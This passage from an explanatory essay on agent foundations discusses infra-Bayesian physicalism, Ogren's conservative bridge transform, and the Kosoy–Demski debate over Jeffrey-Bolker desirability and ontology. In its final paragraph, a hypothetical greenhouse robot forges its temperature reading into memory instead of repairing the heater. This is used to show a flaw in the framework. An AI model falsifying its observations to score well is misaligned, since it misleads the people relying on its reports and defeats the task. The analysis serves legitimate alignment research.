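The reply about an afterlife explains too little, because someone can prefer a world without torture chambers to one with them for reasons other than a belief about what happens after the world ends. Kosoy and Appel also argued that the practical damage might be small, because an AI that had its user's goals but obeyed the principle would mainly go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse. A year later Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

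### A repair and its price

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) avoids the principle, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. It replaces the original bridge transform, now called "liberal", with a "conservative" one. The conservative transform starts from the cases where α is as large as possible and adds only what consistency requires. When the light is always off, it keeps α = {0, 1} and drops the smaller sets, so the agent can be sure that the universe doesn't run the program. This makes the forbidden losses in the table usable.

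The change also allows other rules for agents with several copies. For example, a designer could base the loss on the worst-off copy, so that the robot would gain nothing by simulating a better-off copy of itself.

This is very close to the easy fix of 2021, and it has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw. With the liberal transform, narrowing down a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative transform, using a program with two possible outputs and a universe with only one physical state. Under this transform, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the universe doesn't run the program, but once it learns the output, it concludes that the universe does. If the agent assigns a loss of 1 to the program being run, learning the output raises its loss from 0 to 1. An agent that knows nothing also seems overconfident if it concludes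 that physics and computation have no connection.

It is unknown whether this harms learning, because nobody has yet proved that agents learn under any version of the theory. Ogren calls the lack of such a proof the biggest remaining hole. In the interview, Kosoy expected at least a simple result, that an agent able to find out which universe it is in through an experiment with almost no loss should do about as well as if it had known from the start. She has since suggested that agents can't learn about physics in general, because some mistakes are irreversible, but that with ample computing power they could learn the outputs of programs. That assumes they can ignore the side effects of computing, which they can't do in the Heating Up game.

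Researchers have made some progress in applying the theory to real physics. Kosoy described to Filan a hypothesis for quantum mechanics in which the universe measures every observable quantity. Each quantity taken alone has its usual probabilities, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. She had only sketched a proof that this reproduces the standard predictions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the approach with examples and theorems, but describes the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

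### Desirability without complete worlds

Kosoy's agent still has a loss function on complete descriptions, the pairs (y, α). Demski doubts that an agent needs complete descriptions. He criticizes what he calls the reductive utility view, in which a utility function takes a full description of the universe in the terms of the best available physics, and some program can compute its value. Such an agent is vulnerable to the ontological crises that de Blanc described. It also can't have the goal "press the button eventually", because no program can compute that utility.

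Demski starts from the agent's side, with a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. The agent gives every proposition A a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is how good it would expect things to be if A were true. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the greenhouse robot gives "I read 20° and the greenhouse is warm" a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1, and gives "I read 20° and the greenhouse is cold" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 0. The desirability of "I read 20°" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The robot can divide these propositions further, for instance by whether the plants are healthy, and it never has to reach one that settles every question. Demski thinks there may be no such proposition, since an agent can always add another detail to a world it imagines.

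Preferences over observations need no special treatment here. A robot that cares only about its readings gives "I read 20°" the same desirability whether or not the greenhouse is warm.

In some cases, the agent can also calculate desirabilities for the button problem, even though it could never evaluate a complete history. Suppose the first press comes on day n with probability 0.5 · 2^(−n), and never with probability 0.5. If an eventual press is worth 1, the desirability of "nobody has pressed it by day n" is 1 / (1 + 2^n), which is 1/3 after one day and 1/9 after three.

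Kosoy replied that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a program at random at the start of time and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can calculate. The desirability of "someone presses the button some day, or nobody does" is then uncomputable too.

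### The dispute over ontology

Kosoy agreed with Demski that an agent shouldn't need to know fundamental physics to have a goal. But she thought a utility function could use whatever coarse terms suit the goal, such as people or diamonds, and the agent's knowledge of microscopic physics would help it predict what happens to those things. She also objected that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is at most a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should change their desirabilities when it observes something, and without that it gives little guidance about what to do.

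Demski answered the question about updating with a research program. He hoped to use logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent would receive information about what is good from many sources and keep making its judgments more coherent, perhaps without ever reaching a final utility function. Kosoy wasn't convinced that this would work.

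Demski worried that an agent with a coarse ontology, which left the microscopic details open and assumed the worst about them, would fear every unusual scientific experiment. Kosoy answered that the agent's prior would consist of more detailed versions of the coarse theory, so it would know something about those details. Demski accepted this but still doubted that any one ontology could capture human values, because people combine ways of thinking as different as those of a classical economist and a hippie, and may never finish reconciling them. Kosoy thought that no theory of rationality should be expected to reconcile them. She would treat humans as agents whose preferences change over time, and have an AI learn how those preferences change.

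Her point about coarse ontologies seems right, and it weakens Demski's case considerably. He conceded in the discussion that he had argued against only one view that includes utility functions, and had shown that a plausible alternative exists. His remaining argument is that we should avoid ruling out preferences that people may really have. He would accept agents that have no best policy as long as one can limit how much they lose.

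Another reader was suspicious of the framework because it defines an action's desirability as the utility the agent expects given that it takes that action, which seems to build in evidential decision theory. By that standard, lazy greenhouse software would again look better than careful software, because laziness is a sign of a warm climate. Demski granted the point, but noted that James Joyce, a prominent defender of causal decision theory, also favors the framework.

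Kosoy's complaint that the language is unspecified matters most for a robot that values its readings. "I read 20°" is a sentence in the robot's own language, and nothing in the framework connects it to a physical event. Suppose reading 20° is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The desirability of writing "20°" into memory is then the probability the robot assigns to "I read 20°" given that it writes the number itself. The axioms allow this probability to be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot forges the reading if it is above the 0.8 the robot expects from repairing the heater.
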